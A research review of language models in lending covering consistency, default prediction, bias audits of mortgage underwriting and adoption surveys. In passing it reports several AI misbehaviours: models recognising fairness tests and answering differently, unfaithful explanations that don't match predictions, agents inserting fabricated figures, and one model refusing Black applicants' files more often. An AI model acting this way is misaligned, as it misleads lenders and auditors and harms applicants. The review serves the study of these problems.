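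Some of the variation comes from how providers run the model. They process requests from different customers in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic even when the randomness setting is zero. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which one large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at that setting.

Khatchadourian and Franco ran their own test of five models in 480 runs. With randomness set to zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Their conclusion that small models suit regulated work better is too strong, because the test counted any change of wording as a difference, even if the figures stayed the same. They also did only 16 runs per condition, and both work at IBM, which makes one of the two perfectly consistent models.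 Consistency is also of little use without accuracy, as the small Qwen model's results on tax returns show.

A lender that runs a model on its own computers can remove nearly all of this variation. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) tested a model that the researchers hosted themselves and set up so that other requests in the batch did not affect its replies. The model gave identical replies to over 99.8% of prompts repeated weeks apart.

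*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) found that changing the prompt altered the labels from all three models it tested more than rerunning the same prompt did. Labels from GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were still reasonably consistent across prompts.

Upgrading to a newer version of a model can also reduce accuracy. In Vals AI's test of tax certificates, Google's Gemini Flash scored 68.7% in version 3, then 68.1%, 67.6%, 66.7% and 65.3% in versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but a lender that upgraded four times would have gained no accuracy on this task.

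Other errors don't vary between runs, so majority voting can't fix them. Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question and answer in MortarBench. Gemini got the second set wrong 76% of the time when it had got the first wrong, and 7% of the time when it had got the first right. Most of its errors therefore came from misunderstanding the question or the rule, not from chance.

Repeated-run studies are inexpensive, and a lender can use the same method on its own files. Their results apply less well to lending because they mostly used typed text and measured whether labels or wording changed, while a lender wants to know whether a dollar figure changes when an applicant photographs the same pay stub twice. None of the studies followed a loan from start to finish.

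### Predicting default

Researchers can test a language model that predicts default and a scorecard on the same borrowers. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025) systematically reviewed the field in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*. They found 182 papers from 2020 to 2025, kept 60, and sorted those by type of model, data, explanation and use. The review gives a good overview, but many of the papers concern the tone of news or company reports, and it includes older language models that classify text but don't write it. Some of the papers report that GPT models did well at credit scoring when there was little training data.

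Direct comparisons on loan data are less favourable. They include *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) and Datta and Prahallad's study of credit card clients in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026). LightGBM, XGBoost and random forests all combine the results of many decision trees.

| Study | Language model | AUC | Conventional model | AUC |
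|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* | Gemma-2-9B, the best of three small models | 0.67 | LightGBM | 0.73 |
| *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* | GPT with a simple prompt | 0.51 | XGBoost | 0.64 |
| Datta and Prahallad | Claude Sonnet 5 with 12 examples | 0.72 | Logistic regression | 0.73 |
| | | | Random forest | 0.79 |

Datta and Prahallad tested a language model and a random forest on 2,000 clients, of whom about 442 defaulted. The language model flagged about 398 clients, about 209 of whom defaulted. The random forest flagged about 247, about 165 of whom defaulted. The language model caught more defaulters, but mainly because it flagged more people. In a larger test, the random forest caught at least 56% of defaulters when the researchers weighted defaults more heavily in training, compared with 47% for the language model.

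Giving the forest's estimate to the language model raised its AUC from 0.72 to 0.78, but giving the language model's estimate to the forest did not change the forest's AUC. The language model added no information that the forest didn't already have from the same columns of data. Telling the language model to "act as a trained Random Forest" also made no difference.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables of examples and no tools. Its accuracy fell as they added columns, and beyond about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the more common outcome. The accuracy of eight conventional methods held steady or improved. The credit card data have 23 columns, but Datta and Prahallad's language model still ranked borrowers far better than chance.

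Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that the model had memorised some public datasets. They removed every example of one category from the prompt, then asked the model to label the missing rows. A method that learned only from the prompt couldn't name the missing category, but the model recovered the original labels of two datasets almost perfectly. Good results on a well-known public credit dataset may therefore reflect memorisation. The model's written reasoning also sometimes included rules that its predictions didn't follow, which is another example of unfaithful explanations.

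*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. Pretrained models such as TabPFN-3, which developers train on large numbers of tables, many of them artificial, performed best on average. Their advantage was greatest when there were few borrowers or few defaults. These models return probabilities instead of text, so a bank can check their predictions much as it would check a scorecard's.

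The comparisons are good evidence against replacing a scorecard with a prompted language model when both use the same table. They are weaker evidence about a language model that reads the whole loan file, because its advantage might come from text that a scorecard can't use, such as a business owner's explanation of a bad year. Datta and Prahallad acknowledge that they didn't test this. A language model with tools could train a random forest itself, in which case the lender should validate the forest. Data on past borrowers also leave out the applicants whom lenders refused.

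### People who check the output

All of these experiments tested models without measuring how many of the errors an underwriter would catch. Underwriters may catch a smaller share as models improve, because people tend to miss rare things, such as weapons in X-rayed bags, more often than common ones. Suppose a model makes ten errors per 100 files and the underwriter catches 80% of them, leaving two. A better model makes one error per 100 files, but the underwriter has stopped expecting errors and catches only half, leaving 0.5. A tenfold drop in the model's errors has then produced only a fourfold drop in the errors left after review. These figures are hypothetical, but a lender could measure its own catch rate by planting errors in files.

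*FrontierFinance* reports that the agents' work occasionally contained fabricated values among otherwise valid results, and that these were hard to detect without detailed inspection. An underwriter who only checks whether a figure looks reasonable would probably miss them, while one who compares each figure with its source page is much more likely to catch them.

Extra transactions are easier for a reviewer to correct than missing ones. An underwriter can strike a wrong transaction off a list in seconds, but has to reread the whole statement to find one the model left out. In MortarBench, the confidence ratings cut the share of Gemini's lists with an extra transaction from 37% to 29%, but raised the share with a missing one from zero to 3%. Some lenders would therefore be better off without the ratings.

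In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) tested a policy checker on 11 real corporate loan applications at Erste Bank in Austria. Claude Opus 4.8 first extracted rules from the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy, then checked each application against 36 of them. The extraction was stable, with 33 of 37 rules appearing in all five runs, including every rule an expert considered critical.

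The checker flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about. One of the two misses occurred because the application listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine whether they applied to the new one. The checker also found problems reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

But 106 of the 396 checks, or nearly ten per application, ended in something other than "compliant". Some of these findings were duplicates or false alarms, and Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert, so the number worth a reviewer's time is unknown. If most were not, reviewers might start to dismiss them unread. The study shows that a model can add a useful second check, but it doesn't show how reviewers would respond after a year of seeing ten flags on every file.

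### Documents that are false from the start

An accuracy test marks a model's answer correct if it matches the document, even when the document is false. A borrower can alter a pay stub or use AI to generate one. If the first mortgage applicant's stub says $36 an hour instead of $30, a model that reads it accurately will report base pay of $6,240 a month and a debt-to-income ratio of 37.8%, when the true ratio is 44.8%.

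Arithmetic checks can catch a careless forgery, such as a pay stub whose hourly rate no longer matches the gross pay, but not a generated stub whose figures all add up. A forgery may even be easier to read than a genuine document, because nobody has folded it or photographed it badly, so a clean scan doesn't show that a document is genuine.

It is better to check a borrower's documents against a source the borrower doesn't control, such as the employer, the tax authority or deposit records that the lender obtains directly from the bank. Matching payroll deposits to the stated employer, as in MortarBench, proves little if the borrower supplied both documents. A lender can add altered documents to its test files, and should then count how many the whole process stops, because the model that reads the documents may be unable to detect the changes by itself.

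## Experiments that vary only the applicant's race or another protected trait

Researchers test whether an applicant's race affects a language model's answer by sending it the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's race or something that signals it, and comparing the two answers. Because the applications are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from that change. An accuracy test can't show whether the model would have answered differently if the applicant had been of another race.

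The design comes from hiring research, described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), in which employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names than with white-sounding names, even though their résumés matched. It suits software better than people because a language model can start fresh with each request, while a loan officer would notice a repeated file.

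In an earlier study, *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a language model called CALM for credit scoring. They looked for bias by comparing predictions for different groups in public credit datasets, such as men and women, and found gaps for some traits and not others. But the men and women in such data may also differ in income and debts, so a gap doesn't show that a model responded to sex. Changing only the applicant's sex in a file rules out these other explanations.

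### The first mortgage experiment

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports the first audit of this kind on loan underwriting. The researchers used 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 that lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public data omit credit scores, so they assigned each application scores of 640, 715 and 790. At each score, they labelled the applicant Black in one version and white in another, which made six versions of each application and 6,000 in all.

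Each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo listed the loan amount, property value, income, debt-to-income ratio, state, credit score and race, and asked whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer.

| GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 96% | 87% | 8.5 points |
| Average interest rate | 4.38% | 4.73% | 0.35 points |

The researchers converted these gaps into credit score points. Increasing the score by 61 points raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points and cut the interest rate by 0.69 percentage points. The 8.5-point approval gap is therefore equivalent to about 120 points of credit score (8.5 / 4.3 × 61), and the rate gap to about 30.

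The 120-point figure depends on averaging the effect of credit score over both groups, and the score affected approvals much less for white applicants. The effect for Black applicants alone implies that a Black applicant with an average score would need about 77 more points to match a white applicant's chance of approval. The same adjustment hardly changes the interest rate figure.

Weaker applicants faced larger gaps. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the updated version of the study, reports that this rate gap costs a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on a $334,000 loan.

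Hispanic applicants also did worse than applicants with no stated race, though by much less, and 70-year-olds did slightly worse than 30-year-olds. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

All eight models tested, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The racial gap in approvals varied far more between models. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while GPT-4 approved 87% of both. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, which left little room for a gap. Across the models, the average approval gap was about as large as the effect of a 52-point difference in credit score.

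Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer. Even after ten attempts, it gave a usable answer for only 74% of Black applicants, compared with nearly all white applicants. A lender that automatically sent unanswered applications to a person would have delayed about a quarter of Black applicants and almost no white ones. A test that counted only approvals would not have detected this disparity.

To see whether risk could justify the gap, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to Freddie Mac's records of credit scores and repayment. With race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers with the same credit score, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price). Real lenders had not charged these borrowers significantly more, and the borrowers had not fallen behind on payments significantly more often. The repayment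 comparison is weak, though, because its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way and fewer than 10% of all the borrowers fell behind.

### Telling the model to avoid bias

The researchers then added one sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law instead removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

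The first instruction also changed the results for white applicants. Their average recommended rate fell by 0.11 points, and credit score had less effect on price. A lender that adds such an instruction therefore changes how its model prices risk and needs to repeat its other tests.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five models with downloadable weights, all available by July 2024, on simulated borrowers who differed only in race. On average, the models approved minority applicants less often or offered them worse terms. Cook and Kazinnik argue that instructing a model to avoid bias may mask the bias without removing it, because race still affects the model's internal calculations.

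Their alternative is a control vector, a fixed adjustment to the numbers passing through the network that counteracts the influence of race. It cut the average gap in loan terms by about a third, and by up to 70% in the worst cases. The method requires access to the network, so a lender can't use it on a model rented through an ordinary service. A lender that can only change the prompt can still measure whether the change closes the gap. If the gap stays closed on thousands of the lender's own files, the hidden calculation matters less, but the lender should measure again after any change to the prompt or model.

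### Would a lender tell the model the applicant's race?

Bowen and colleagues concede that lenders are unlikely to deliberately give a model the applicant's race. Lenders collect this information on mortgage applications so that others can check for discrimination later, but they are not allowed to use it in underwriting.

Race could still reach the model by accident. The standard US data file for mortgage applications includes the borrower's demographics, as Toles and colleagues note, so software that passes the whole file to a language model also passes race unless someone removes it, which is easy to do.

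Indirect signals are harder to remove. A surname, an address, an employer such as a historically Black college, or a letter explaining a late payment in the applicant's own English can all suggest race or national origin. The 2025 version of the mortgage experiment tested two of these signals without stating race:

- **Names.** With names that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black, GPT-4 Turbo approved 1.3 points fewer applications than with white-sounding names and recommended rates 0.10 points higher.
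- **Cities.** Each state's city with the largest Black share of the population got rates 0.06 points higher than the city with the smallest. The difference in approvals was not significant.

Using names instead of stating race produced an approval gap about 15% as large and a rate gap 29% as large. Names and cities may suggest things besides race, such as wealth, although the prompts gave the applicant's income.

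A model that shows no bias when a lender varies one signal of a protected trait may still be biased when another signal varies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarises a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. The paper also cites research in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone, which a lender that varied only names would not detect. A lender can test more kinds of signal by having a language model write two versions of each application, one that clearly shows a trait and one that clearly doesn't, with as few other changes as possible. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used this method for loan approvals.

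The objection has some support. When Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real borrowers' figures with no race, name or city, Black borrowers got rates 0.30 points higher on average, but the gap shrank to an insignificant 0.06 points after accounting for credit risk. A lender that wants a recommendation from a language model can reduce the danger by sending it only the figures. This doesn't work for a model that reads documents, because it needs the names to check whose pay stub or bank account it is reading.

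### How many pairs it takes to find a gap

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its model's approval rate is 1.3 percentage points higher for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. It submits each application twice, changing only the name. If the model approves only the version with the white-sounding name in 2.3% of pairs and only the version with the Black-sounding name in 1.0%, the gap is 1.3 points and the decisions differ in 3.3% of pairs.

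For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs roughly

pairs = 7.85 × (share of pairs with different answers) / gap²

which is 7.85 × 0.033 / 0.013², or about 1,530 pairs. If it instead put white-sounding names on one set of files and Black-sounding names on a different set, it would need about 7,340 files in each, because differences between the files would obscure the effect of the names.

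The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, assuming a 92% approval rate for white applicants and a model that favours the Black applicant in 1% of pairs.

| Gap in approvals | Pairs needed | Files per group without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 points | 115 | 230 |
| 3.7 points | 330 | 1,010 |
| 1.3 points | 1,530 | 7,340 |

A small gap in denial rates is worth looking for. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that a gap of one to two percentage points between minority and white mortgage applicants remained after accounting for observable risk factors, and that unobserved risk explained at least some of it. A lender that tests 200 pairs could miss a gap of that size in its model.

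Recent studies are large enough to detect small gaps. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, about the number needed to detect a gap of 1.3 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of résumés per model, enough to detect a gap of about 0.3 points if 3% of pairs get different answers.

The lender needs more pairs if the model's answers vary randomly from run to run. If 10% of pairs get different answers instead of 3.3%, the lender needs about 4,600 pairs to find the same 1.3-point gap.

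### Newer models show smaller or reversed gaps

The models in the first mortgage experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and results since then point in several directions.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, tested 18 models on a $10,000 consumer loan. Every applicant earned $50,000, had a credit score of 680 and paid $500 a month on other debts. The prompts varied race, sex, age, citizenship and education, and the models rated each of the 32 combinations ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants on average, and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. White men without degrees averaged 75.9, and Black women with degrees averaged 78.8.

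Fourteen of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower than white applicants, so a lender can't rely on the average across models to predict what its own model will do. Whether these differences would change a decision depends on the cut-off. If the lender approved anyone above 77, the average white man without a degree would be rejected and the average Black woman with one would be approved. With a cut-off of 60, both would be approved. The experiment used only one set of finances, so it doesn't show whether the gap grows for weaker applicants, as it did in the mortgage experiment.

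Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models applications for jobs, credit and medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applications, approved or rejected them, and ranked them against each other. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, one or two would look significant by chance.

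The result doesn't rule out a small effect in lending. Files with Black-sounding names received ratings 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, a gap that would have been statistically significant without the correction. The test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.042 points or more. It also used 12 credit files, each with 40 different names, so it provides little evidence about unusual borrowers.

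| Study | Models | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Race stated | Approvals 8.5 points lower for Black applicants |
| Bowen and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Names | Approvals 1.3 points lower for Black-sounding names |
| Chupilkin | 18 models | Race stated | Ratings 0.94 points in 100 higher for Black applicants |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models | Names | No significant gap |

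The change may come from better training, since Vohra and Ravikiran note that the direction of bias in the résumé study also reversed between older and newer models. But the lending studies differ in their loans, signals and questions as well as their models, and none ran old and new models through the same mortgage test. A preference for Black applicants also creates legal risk for a lender, because fair lending law forbids treating applicants differently by race, whichever group benefits.

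Lenders running their own tests can learn from two problems in this research. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black-sounding names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but those names had ended up on weaker applications. On identical applications, the difference was 0.01. The models also recognised obvious tests. When shown four identical applications with different names and asked to pick the request's purpose from a list, they chose a fairness test every time, and they ranked the applications equally. When shown one application and allowed to answer freely, none described it as a bias test, so a lender should send its files one at a time.

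Evidence on business lending is more limited, and the most relevant experiment tested people using AI. Youngjoo Jung studied loan officers who assessed entrepreneurs and found that their bias came from favoring men rather than penalizing women. Paying the officers for performance eliminated this bias. But officers using generative AI were more likely to follow its suggestions to approve low-quality loans when the applicant had a male name. A paired test of the model alone would not detect this, because the bias arises in how people use its advice.

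### Document readers and lenders' own systems

In nearly all of these experiments, a model judges an applicant, but many lenders will use models only to read documents. Toles and colleagues came closest to testing that use. They added a deposit from a named person to a bank statement and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names.

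Names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script raised the average. With the same names in Latin letters, as a US bank statement would normally print them, the models flagged 52.9%, and GPT-5.5 flagged none. The question also encouraged guessing by asking which deposits "could be" foreign. Keeping only the deposits a model was most confident about narrowed the average gap from 58 to 33 points. Even so, a lender using one of the models that flagged more deposits might ask an applicant named Garcia, but not one named Smith, to explain a gift from a relative.

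None of these experiments tests whether a model calculates a different income from identical pay stubs with different names. They also use general-purpose models with short prompts, whereas a lender might fine-tune a model (train it further) on its own past decisions. That could make the model reproduce the lender's past prejudices or reduce the effect of names on its output. CALM was fine-tuned for credit, but its bias tests compared groups of borrowers and didn't isolate the effect of a name. To measure that effect, a lender would have to run paired files through its finished system, including the prompt and any surrounding code.

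Even that would miss errors that depend on the type of income. In the earlier example, the model misreads some overtime records, and people in group B earn overtime more often than people in group A. The model makes the same mistake when the name on the file changes, so a paired test shows no gap, even though the lender wrongly refuses more people from group B.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) documents a similar problem at an online lender, where a conventional model that ignored race and sex still produced disparities because its errors in estimating risk differed between groups. Adding race and sex to the model could narrow the gap but would be illegal disparate treatment. Errors in reading documents are easier to fix. The lender can measure accuracy separately for overtime, self-employment and each common form, then correct the model's errors on the types of document it misreads.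 In the example, that would help group B most without the model using anyone's race.

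## What surveys and lenders report about use

The harm a flawed model can do depends on how many lenders use it and what they use it for. Surveys are the main evidence on both. As of late 2026, they show that financial firms and mortgage lenders use AI widely, mostly for internal tasks. They give little sign that generative models decide who gets a loan, but most of their questions would not detect a model that only supplies the income figure used in that decision.

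### The official reports

The US government's main report on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 19 May 2025. GAO reviewed research and interviewed regulators, financial firms and technology companies, so the report describes what firms use AI for but doesn't measure how many use it. GAO warned that AI could lead to bias in lending. It also found that the National Credit Union Administration lacked key tools for overseeing AI, because the agency's model risk guidance had too little detail and the agency had no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions.

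The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), came out on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned against reading too much into the trend because the respondents and the scope had changed. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to respond before the survey closed on 31 July, but participation was voluntary, and firms with AI projects to report may have been more willing to take part.

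Unlike most surveys, this one separates generative models from older machine learning. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, while foundation models (the large pretrained models behind most generative tools) made up 17% of use cases in the 2024 survey. The two categories aren't identical, but the difference in wording alone can't explain a gap this large.

A few firms have a big influence on the 56% figure. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of the total (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), and almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. If firms reported 1,000 systems in all, and 80% of the top ten's 430 were generative, only 216 of the other 570 would be generative, or 38%. The generative share at a typical firm could be well below 56%.

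Most of the growth has been in less important systems. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, yet the number of highly material systems rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms answered. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems, and no other business area accounted for more than 11%. Lending's share is therefore at most 11%, unless firms counted some loan-processing tools under operations, as they might with document readers.

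### Supporting a decision or making one

Of the 105 firms in the British survey, about 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
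| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of respondents, or about nine firms, were using agents or planned to use them in the coming year for sensitive work such as making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. This is the best available evidence that British firms haven't handed lending decisions to agents, but it isn't specific to credit. Approving a customer outcome at an insurer, for example, might mean approving a claim.

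The question would also miss the income reader in the mortgage example. The reader isn't an agent and the 43% limit isn't AI, so the lender could truthfully answer that no agent approves anything, even though a wrong income figure can determine whether the loan is approved.

"Decision support" is just as hard to interpret. It could mean looking up a paragraph of the lending policy or recommending a refusal that an underwriter accepts after a glance. To find out how much influence the models have, a regulator would need to ask how often staff depart from the models' recommendations.

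Comparisons with 2024 are difficult for a similar reason. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported from the earlier survey that 2% of AI *use cases* involved fully autonomous decision-making and 55% involved some automated decision-making. The 2026 figure is 2% of *firms* and covers only agents, so the matching percentages don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

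### Mortgage lenders: 95% or 17%

The results of two 2026 surveys of American mortgage lenders appear to conflict. *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority* (McNamara, 2026) reported in July that more than 80% of lenders were evaluating AI tools but only 17% had them in live production workflows. *Mortgage industry AI adoption lags financial services sector* (Kingsley, 2026) reported in September that nearly 95% were actively deploying AI in at least one way.

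The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) produced the September figure with Boston Consulting Group and AARMR, a national association of state mortgage regulators. They ran the survey online from April to July, and its participants account for about 40% of annual mortgage lending by volume. The survey covered 38 uses of AI, including sales and marketing, servicing and corporate functions as well as making loans.

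A lender that uses AI only to write marketing emails would therefore count towards the 95%, even if its underwriters calculated every borrower's income by hand. Coverage by volume is also a poor measure of use among small lenders, because a few very large companies could account for most of the 40%. These differences explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since 80% of the September respondents had fully scaled at least one use. The two samples were probably quite different too.

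On average, respondents had about 10 of the 38 uses in production, or roughly a quarter. This average is more informative than either headline, but it doesn't show how many respondents used a generative model to read pay stubs, since the 10 could be any of the 38.

Regulatory uncertainty was the most common barrier in the MBA survey, cited by 59% of respondents. The MBA, the industry's trade association, had a reason to highlight this result, because in June it had called for a "unified, principles-based risk management framework". But state regulators helped run the survey, which makes the finding more credible. The survey opened in the month federal agencies excluded generative AI from their new guidance and closed before the state and OCC examiner guides came out, so the same lenders might feel less uncertain now.

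Mortgage lenders have adopted AI more slowly than a 2018 survey suggested they might. *More Than 25 Percent of Lenders Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2018) reports that a Fannie Mae survey found 26% of lenders using AI or machine learning and suggested the share could reach 60% within two years. Five years later, 29% were using it, 22% on a limited or trial basis and 7% in full deployment, according to *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use* (National Mortgage News). More lenders were experimenting than in 2018, but fewer had fully deployed the technology.

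Predictions from 2026 deserve the same caution. All the lenders in the MBA survey expected to spend more on AI over the next year. In the consultancy BRG's survey *AI in Financial Institutions* (2026), 94% of respondents at financial institutions expected adoption to increase. Spending plans for the coming year are easier to meet than adoption forecasts, but the money may go to pilots that are never used in underwriting.

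### Credit models are not all generative

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of surveyed financial firms were using AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond, compared with 79% for automating internal processes and 74% for customer support.

Many of the firms in the 54% are probably using the kind of machine learning that the 2026 guidance still covers, because most credit risk models are statistical. "Pilot stage or beyond" would also include a short trial that never affected an applicant.

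The BRG survey puts credit scoring, verification, risk assessment and pricing decisions into a single category, "underwriting and pricing". A lender that uses a language model to verify employment and a lender that uses a decision-tree model to set interest rates would tick the same box, although they face different risks and rules.

| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
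| National Mortgage News, on Fannie Mae's 2023 survey | Senior mortgage executives | AI or machine learning, fully deployed | 7% |
| McNamara | Mortgage lenders | AI in live production workflows | 17% |
| Kingsley, on the MBA survey | Firms with about 40% of US mortgage lending | At least one of 38 uses in deployment | Nearly 95% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Financial firms worldwide | AI for credit risk modelling, pilots included | 54% |
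| DIGIT, on the Bank of England and FCA survey | 105 UK financial firms | Agents for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes, plans included | At most 9% |

None of the five results is the share of lenders that use a generative model to calculate income.

### Brokers use general-purpose tools

A generative model can also affect a loan file before the lender receives it. AD Mortgage's *Technology in the Mortgage Industry* (2026) surveyed over 250 mortgage brokers in April. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training* reports that 55% used AI regularly, about 35% considered themselves daily users and 13% hadn't used it. General-purpose generative tools were the most popular kind, and 76.5% of brokers used them.

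AD Mortgage, a lender that works with brokers, found many of the survey's respondents through its own partner network, so the sample may not be typical. The survey is still a warning for lenders that test only their own software. If a broker asks a chatbot to add up an applicant's overtime and types the result into the application, the lender receives a figure from a model that isn't in its inventory. The lender would catch a mistake by recalculating the income from the original documents, but not by comparing the application with the broker's own summary.

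### What lenders say about their own systems

The largest mortgage lenders talk about AI mainly as a way to handle more loans without hiring. Inman's *Mortgage Lenders See AI As Crucial To Playing In The Big Leagues* (2025) reported that Rocket Mortgage and United Wholesale Mortgage were counting on AI to help them grow when mortgage rates fell. In May 2025, Fannie Mae surveyed 240 senior executives at lenders of all sizes and found that mid-size lenders were shifting from cutting costs to investing in AI and other technology. KPMG's *2025 mortgage executive research* (2025) reports that most lenders and servicers are testing AI for fraud detection, document management and chatbots, also hoping to process more loans with the same staff.

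These are statements about strategy, which can't be right or wrong the way an error rate can. Speed claims are more specific but often lack a source. American Banker describes AI-backed software that takes minutes to do work that used to take hours, but gives no measurement. In the same article, John Geertsema of the consulting firm Capco describes vendors pitching their products with "We did this at bank A, bank B and bank C". A bank hearing that pitch would want to know whether bank A's loans resemble its own and who timed the work.

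Even an accurate speed figure is of little use without the share of files that a person reviews. Suppose an underwriter takes 45 minutes to calculate an income, software takes 3 minutes, and checking the software's answer takes 10 minutes. As in the earlier example, the software gets 2% of files wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the files they check.

| | Review every file | Review one file in ten |
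|---|---|---|
| Average time per file | 13 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Errors left in 1,000 files | 6 | About 19 |

The lender in the second column would have more impressive results to announce, but also three times as many wrong incomes. Reported cost savings have the same weakness, since most of the saving comes from reducing the underwriter's time.

Accuracy figures published with the method behind them are rarer, and the best ones come from bank research rather than marketing. BMO's test on scanned mortgage documents and Erste Bank's test of a policy checker are described in enough detail for a reader to dispute their conclusions. But they measured performance on a chosen set of files, so a lender's error rate in routine use could be higher or lower.

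A lender has little incentive to publish that rate. Rocket and United Wholesale Mortgage both have publicly traded parent companies, and securities law penalises materially misleading statements to investors. But the law generally lets a company choose which true figures to promote. A lender that found its software twice as fast as its underwriters but slightly less accurate could announce only the speed. Lenders must describe their AI to Fannie Mae on request, but not to applicants.

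### Who checks the models

Firms report having AI policies more often than they report checking their systems. Of the 105 British firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. So at least four firms in ten had rules for AI without reporting that they monitored it. A firm can easily confirm in a survey that it has a policy, but this doesn't show how often it compares income figures with pay stubs.

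Models from outside suppliers are the weakest area. Wraight reports that suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems. Their share of the highly material ones was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

That leaves many firms poorly placed when a supplier changes the model. A vendor's assurance applies to the version the vendor tested, and a firm without ongoing monitoring would probably learn of a change only if the vendor announced it. Applying model risk principles to vendor models was the most common governance problem, cited by about 54% of firms. Britain's broad definition of a model hasn't made this easy for the firms subject to it.

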